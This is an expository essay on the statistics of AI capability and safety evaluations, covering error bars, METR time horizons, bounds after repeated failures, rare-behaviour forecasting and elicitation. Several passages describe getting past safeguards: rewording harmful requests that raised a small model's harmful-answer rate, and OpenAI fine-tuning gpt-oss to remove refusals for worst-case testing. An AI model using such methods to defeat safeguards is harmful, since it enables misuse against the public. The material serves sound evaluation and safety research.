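Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. One scores 83%, with a 95% interval of 80.7–85.3%, and the other scores 87%, with a 95% interval of 84.9–89.1%. Because the intervals overlap slightly, many readers would conclude that the difference could easily be luck.

That conclusion is wrong even if the models took separate tests. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which here is 1.6 points. Dividing the four-point gap by 1.6 gives a *z*-score of 2.5, above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Checking for overlap is too strict because two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap is about 1.4 times what this test requires.

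Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can do better still by comparing them question by question. Say that both were right on 770 questions and both wrong on 70. On 60 questions only the first model was right, and on 100 only the second was. The 840 questions on which they agree don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, the 160 disagreements should split about evenly, and the *z*-score for the split is

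*z* = (100 − 60)/√(100 + 60) ≈ 3.2

Equally good models would produce a split this uneven fewer than 2 times in 1,000. Pairing cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. An outsider can't do this calculation from two published percentages. Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences and the correlation between the models' scores.

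Miller also invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a table of scores can mislead. Dreadnought would look better to most readers because it leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 points in coding and 2.7 in multilingual maths, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, a mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is too large to put down to chance, because the mathematics test has 5,000 questions. The coding test has only 164, and the multilingual test consists of 250 problems translated into ten languages, so its questions are clustered.

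An evaluator can work out beforehand whether a test has enough questions to detect a given difference in scores. Under Miller's assumptions about how scores vary, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. A test with 198 questions would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more with one run per question, or 7.5 points or more with ten runs.

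### Small tests

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Tests of advanced abilities often have few results, because each task is expensive to build and run. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the theorem for small tests and measure how often the usual intervals fail.

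They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They had set the true success rates themselves, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from bootstrapping, which resamples the test's own results many times to see how much the score varies, also fell short of 95%. Miller recommends the usual interval, but for tests with many questions, so the two papers conflict less than it may seem.

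The usual formula fails most obviously when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, which suggests complete certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. The intervals given earlier for the cyber ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals.

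| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% |
| 12 of 12 | 100–100% | 76–100% | 74–100% |
| 83 of 100 | 76–90% | 74–89% | 74–90% |
| 830 of 1,000 | 81–85% | 81–85% | 81–85% |

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by assuming that every true success rate is equally likely, then updates on the results. For 83 correct out of 100, this again gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this interval. People often read confidence intervals this way too, but that is a mistake.

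A graded statement needs a probability that the claim is true, and the Bayesian calculation can provide one. For example, after 83 correct answers out of 100, the probability that the true rate is above 75% is about 97%. The same approach can be extended to clustered questions. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered tests, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every test size. The calculation depends on the starting assumption, which can noticeably change the answer when there are only ten results.

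### This test, or questions like it?

An evaluator can use a score of 83 out of 100 to describe either how well a model does on the questions in a particular test or how well it would do on all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

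Imagine a model that gives the same answers on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 83%, with no uncertainty, because rerunning the test would change nothing. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, with an interval from 74% to 89%. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of tasks, but a claim about what a model can do usually concerns generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

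Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The analysis assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates the abilities and difficulties together, and then averages *p* over the whole curve to get generalized accuracy. When the assumptions fit the data, the estimates are similar to simple averages but have narrower intervals.

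The method also shows differences that an average score does not. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, their results were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. By Miller's formula, an evaluator seeking a more precise score would gain more from extra questions on the tables and from extra runs on the arguments. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

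HiBayES, a 2025 framework from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach to similar problems. It suits evaluations with fewer than 20 results and with several levels, such as repeated attempts at tasks from different areas of cybersecurity. The estimate for each task draws partly on the results for related tasks. If a model succeeds in both attempts at one task but in only 30% of attempts at similar ones, the estimate for that task will be well below 100%. This makes better use of a few expensive runs, provided the tasks are similar.

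All these methods assume that the test questions represent a larger pool. But the people who write the questions often drop the ones that are too easy for current models, so the interval applies at best to other questions that the same people would have written and kept. A hospital's questions could be quite different, and no formula can correct for that.

### METR's time horizon

Some headline figures aren't averages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model is expected to complete half the time. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long, since models usually finish much faster than people.

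Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a horizon of four hours would then succeed at 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon depends on results at every length, so a model can have a four-hour horizon even if METR tested it on very few four-hour tasks.

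METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It resamples the tasks many times, refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon varies. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval was more than four times the estimate. Later that month, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The top of the interval fell to 2.3 times the new estimate.

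Then the longer set became too easy for the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she doesn't take the exact number literally. There are few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long many of them take humans. The model also succeeded at nearly everything, so a handful of failures determined where the curve fell to 50%. When a resample leaves out some of those failures, the fitted horizon rises sharply, which is why the interval stretches much further above the estimate than below it.

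Resampling the tasks doesn't capture errors in the human times, which the calculation treats as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. METR's data therefore support claims about the trend better than claims about a particular model's horizon in hours.

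The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

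METR's more recent work relies less on a single number. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days, to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Five tasks are a very small sample, so any conclusion has to rest mostly on judgement about what each one shows. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

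### What no error bar covers

A standard error describes how much a score would change with other questions or runs. It doesn't account for possible leaked questions or weak elicitation, and it can't show whether the test measures the ability it is named for (construct validity). A test called "reasoning" may mostly measure reading comprehension or arithmetic, and adding 10,000 more questions of the same kind would reduce the standard error without correcting that mismatch.

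*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Many published claims therefore lack both an error bar and a clear account of what the score measures. The error bar is easier to add, since anyone with the results for each question can calculate it.

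Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that chose a model for writing code by the overall number would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

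Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, none of which met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the benchmark index, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

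*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round, suggests three reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Real tasks also require a model to gather context and deal with complications that a self-contained question leaves out.

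The 17-point gap is also uncertain, because the tasks come from one research organisation, whose staff also judged the results, and another employer's work might rank the models differently. The study is stronger evidence that models tied on the index can perform differently at work than that one of them is better at work in general. An evaluator who has only the index could reasonably report that the two models perform about equally well on a broad set of benchmarks, but would have to test them on research before saying they are equally good at it.

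## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent?

No number of failures can show that a model's success rate is exactly zero. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost always fail all of the first thousand. But an evaluator can use a one-sided test to show that the rate is probably below some limit. The evaluator chooses a limit that matters, *p*₀, before running the model, and afterwards checks whether the results would be surprising if the true rate were *p*₀ or higher.

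Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at rates relevant to policy.

### The limit after zero successes

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 5%, 60 straight failures would happen only 4.6% of the time. By the usual standard, which accepts a 5% risk of error, the evaluator can conclude that the rate is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the failures leave open:

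*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 60 of 60 independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.9%. For *n* failures, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A two-sided 95% interval for the same 60 failures would reach 6.0%, because it allows only a 2.5% risk of error at each end.

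| Failures, with no successes | Highest rate left open | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites common advice to build test suites of 10 to 50 cases. That may be enough to find frequent faults, but even 50 clean results don't rule out a fault rate of 5.8%.

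### Choosing the rate that matters

The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even at a success rate of 1% per attempt, someone who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

If an attacker could make 100 attempts and the developer wants to keep the chance of any success below 10%, *p*₀ has to be about 0.105%. Ruling out a success rate that high takes 2,844 failures, or about 28 for every attempt the attacker could make. A *p*₀ of 5% might be acceptable if a failed attempt would alert the defenders and end the attack, but it should be much lower if thousands of people could try in private.

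The formula applies to one task with a fixed success rate, and an average over many tasks can be misleading. Suppose a model averages a 1% success rate across 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, extra attempts won't solve any more. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how success rates vary between tasks, using most of the attempts on the hardest ones. This predicted the results of many attempts better than extending a trend line through the averages. But the method assumes that each attempt starts afresh, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts.

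Kaur compared eight widely used safety test suites with these requirements. The suites mostly measure how often a model produces harmful output, which depends on propensity as well as capability, but the same arithmetic applies. Seven of the eight have enough prompts to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts, so a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on it.

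Larger tests stop being practical for the rarest events. Kaur calculates that if the rate that worries an evaluator is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 trials without the event wouldn't double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Kaur argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence for a weapons risk this rare, but doesn't say that any particular risk is.

### Will a safe model pass?

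Statistical power is the probability that a test will support a claim when the claim is true. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the evaluator wants to show that it is below 5%. A test of 59 attempts that allows no successes has a power of only 55%, because a model with a 1% rate often succeeds at least once by luck. The evaluator can improve the power by planning more attempts and allowing a few successes:

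| Planned attempts | Most successes allowed | Power if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

In each of these plans, a model with a true success rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. A model that passes with two successes can do the task, so the evaluator may claim only that it succeeds less than 5% of the time.

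Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for this problem and apply them to published data. They conclude that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. In an extreme case, a ten-attempt test has zero power to show that a success rate is below 1%, because even ten failures are consistent with a rate as high as 26%.

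Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, compared with 299 responses, none of them harmful, to show that one model's rate is below 1%. A test large enough to show that an updated model meets a fixed limit can therefore be too small to show that the update made it safer.

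### Stopping early

Evaluators are often tempted to add attempts when a result disappoints them. Suppose an evaluator plans 59 attempts, extends the test to 93 after one success, and then to 124 after a second. Each plan on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true success rate is 5%, but trying them in turn raises that chance to about 9%.

An evaluator who hasn't fixed the number of attempts in advance can use a sequential test. The evaluator keeps a running score that starts at 1 and compares how well success rates of 1% and 5% predict the results. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. When the score reaches 20, the evaluator can claim that the success rate is below 5%. If the true rate is 5% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues.

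This score is an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, so winnings that large are evidence against the hypothesis. E-values can remain valid even when the evaluator picks each test case based on earlier results, as people probing a model for weaknesses usually do.

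In this example, a model that never succeeds passes after 73 attempts, compared with 124 in the fixed plan that allows two successes. Each success means the model needs about 39 more failures to pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a related method, the sequential probability ratio test, which also has a lower limit at which the evaluator gives up. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

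### Testing many capabilities

A developer may test a model for ten dangerous capabilities at once. If the model's true success rate on each is exactly 1%, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it below 1%, the chance of at least one wrong result is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 straight failures per capability instead of 299, or 5,280 in all.

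Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide a Simes correction. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard to each one after the first. This can save attempts when several results are strong, but unlike Bonferroni, it relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

An evaluator who reports ten separate findings needs to correct for multiple tests to keep the chance that any of them wrongly clears the model at or below 5%. The correction is unnecessary if a developer will release the model only if it passes all ten tests. If the model has even one of the capabilities at a rate of 1% or more, it has to pass that test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The single claim that all ten rates are below 1% therefore needs only 299 failures per capability.

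### Estimating successes too rare to see

Evaluators can sometimes forecast rare behaviors they haven't yet observed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model that gave no harmful answers in a small test would give some when many more people used it. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

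The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. With 1,000 queries, they can observe the 1-in-1,000 query and forecast the 1-in-100,000 query.

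The method was tested on queries about 19 chemical and biological hazards, using several Claude models. Of the forecasts that used only 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. Some forecasts were much further off, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

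Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's responses. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original test set, while a popular model handles billions of queries.

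Measuring the individual probabilities can also take a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. If the copy gives harmful answers half the time and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each one, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples.

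The experiments also show that a single attempt can be misleading. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on one try, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries per request. The weighting method needs access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on small models giving single replies, with another model judging the answers.

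These methods work best for questions about whether a model will give an answer it has already learned. Taking over a network involves a long series of actions, and nobody can easily calculate the probability that a failed attempt would have succeeded, so sixty failures don't provide the small probabilities needed to fit a line.

One alternative is to divide a long task into stages. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-stage task, starting each model ten times from a prepared position at the beginning of each stage. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), all 40 unguided runs of each model failed, and Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. By the same statistical standard, 40 failures at the whole task would have been consistent with a success rate of up to nearly 9%. The staged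 limit is much lower because it is the product of the probabilities for four stages. However, a model working alone may reach each stage in a different position from the prepared one. Højmark and colleagues later found that estimates from stages can be lower than the true success rate on the whole task.

### What counts as an attempt

The calculation for 60 failures assumes that the attempts were independent and made under the conditions the claim covers. A shared fault can break this assumption. If the evaluator gave the model an expired password in every run, all 60 attempts would fail for that reason and would provide no evidence about the model's skill.

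The 60 attempts also took place on a single network. A model might reliably take over one in five networks of this size and always fail on the rest. If the evaluator picks one network at random, such a model has an 80% chance of failing all 60 attempts. A single attempt on each of 14 different networks would be better evidence, because the model would fail all 14 only about 4% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each task its own success rate.

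Evaluators can also miscount attempts. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 listed 4 prompts out of 328 on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per response. The opposite mistake is to treat every message from a human tester as a separate attempt. If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial.

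A very low upper limit on the chance of a behavior under one prompt may be weak evidence about other prompts, because small changes in conditions can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues asked another AI model to reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective of 25 rewordings.

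*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. The 4.9% limit is consistent with this, because it is an upper bound on a success rate under the tested conditions and doesn't cover methods that nobody tried.

### How the starting assumption changes the answer

A Bayesian calculation can turn the 60 failures into a probability that the claim is true, but the answer depends on the starting assumption, called the prior. The table shows three priors for the network example. The third treats an earlier model's record of two successes in 100 attempts as if it belonged to the new model.

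| Prior | Below 5%, after 60 failures | Below 1%, after 60 failures | Below 1%, after 299 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 96% | 46% | 95% |
| Even odds that the model can't do the task at all; otherwise every rate equally likely | Over 99% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Two successes in 100 attempts by a similar model | 99% | 22% | 76% |

Under all three priors, the failures support the claim that the success rate is below 5%. The probability that it is below 1% ranges from 22% to 99% after 60 failures, depending mostly on what the evaluator already believed. More failures narrow this range, but even after 299, the prior based on the earlier model's record leaves a 24% chance that the rate is 1% or higher. An evaluator who claims a rate below 1% after only 60 failures should state the prior and defend it. If a previous version of the model has sometimes succeeded, a prior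 that gives even odds that the new one can't do the task at all would be hard to justify.

The same approach can take into account how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The regulator would need 915 trials without harm before approving the model. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator would need 9,204. A regulator who was more suspicious of the model at the start would need more trials in both cases.

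## How do evaluators know they have seen the best a model can do?

Sixty failed attempts can show that a model rarely takes over a network with a particular prompt, set of tools and token budget, but it might succeed often with better elicitation. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues made such comparisons in 2023, with much weaker models. Newer studies measure how much individual methods add to a score.

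### Prompts, software and repeated attempts

Whether a model attempts a task can depend on how the prompt is worded, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. A bad prompt can also lower the score of a model that does attempt the task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that became less accurate because the benchmark's instructions conflicted with those in the software around the model (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026).

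Evaluators who try many prompts can also overestimate a model, because the best-scoring prompt may suit only the questions they tried it on. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune the prompt and settings on most of the others, and keep 20–30% for the final score, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning.

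Software can matter as much as wording. A scaffold is software that lets a model act as an agent by running its commands and feeding back the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a test of general research tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop of thinking and acting, and 84% with a scaffold that had it plan, act and review its progress in separate roles.

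This 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap for the same model is 14 points. The simple loop also came with different tools, so the structure of the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Starace ran every model with its extended reasoning turned off. On the harder level, Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points, so an evaluator can't assume that a gain measured on one model applies to another.

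A developer's own software doesn't always get the best performance from its model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but METR thought Codex would still do worse in a direct comparison.

Extra attempts also raise scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let six models submit several answers during a run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

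On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model got feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, but only 9 points without it. Which figure is more relevant depends on the use. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test. A patient who gets five different diagnoses from a model can't tell which one is correct, so the lower figure is more relevant there.

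### Computing time per task

McFadyen and colleagues also raised the number of tokens a model could use in each run. The table shows the average gain over the token limits that published evaluations typically use. Where those limits vary, the table uses the highest as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
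| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The gains in software engineering are small partly because evaluators already use generous limits there. When the limit instead starts at 1 million tokens and rises to 10 million, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within a very small budget.

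Models do much better on hacking tests when they have a larger token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

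AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

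### Worst-case fine-tuning

Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's misuse detector in 30%. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a version of the model without safeguards. They can also train the model on similar tasks to bring out more of its ability.

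*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing them in 2025. The models have open weights, which means anyone can download the numerical settings they learned in training and alter them. Tests of the released versions alone would therefore have missed what a determined user could turn them into.

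The evaluators first chose to imitate a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialized data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behavior the trainers want, to make the model comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities.

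Next, they trained the model for each field. For biology, they used specialist data and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They compared the results with those of the original gpt-oss, other open-weight models, and o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold, as well as with human experts' scores where they had them.

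The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and could browse the web. On one test of written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and browsing rarely helped. Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. Neither version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful runs and choose between several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points. Many of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a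 promising approach.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on the others. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and found that even the altered model did not reach the "High" threshold in either field.

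This is much better evidence than failures by the released model would have been, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it was. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. If testers had missed some of o3's abilities, a model that scored below it could still be above the threshold.

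### Can an evaluator set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024) that evaluations give only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best prompt, scaffold or training method. In one test from that period, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

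Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could, in principle, assess whether people will be able to misuse a model. Evaluators would only need to know what those people could get the model to do, which may be less than the most it can do. If the evaluators are better at elicitation than any attacker, their failure to elicit a dangerous capability is a good reason to think that attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time did not meet this standard.

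The argument doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use its abilities better than any human tester could. Fine-tuning might draw out abilities that people can demonstrate, but evaluators have no training examples for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

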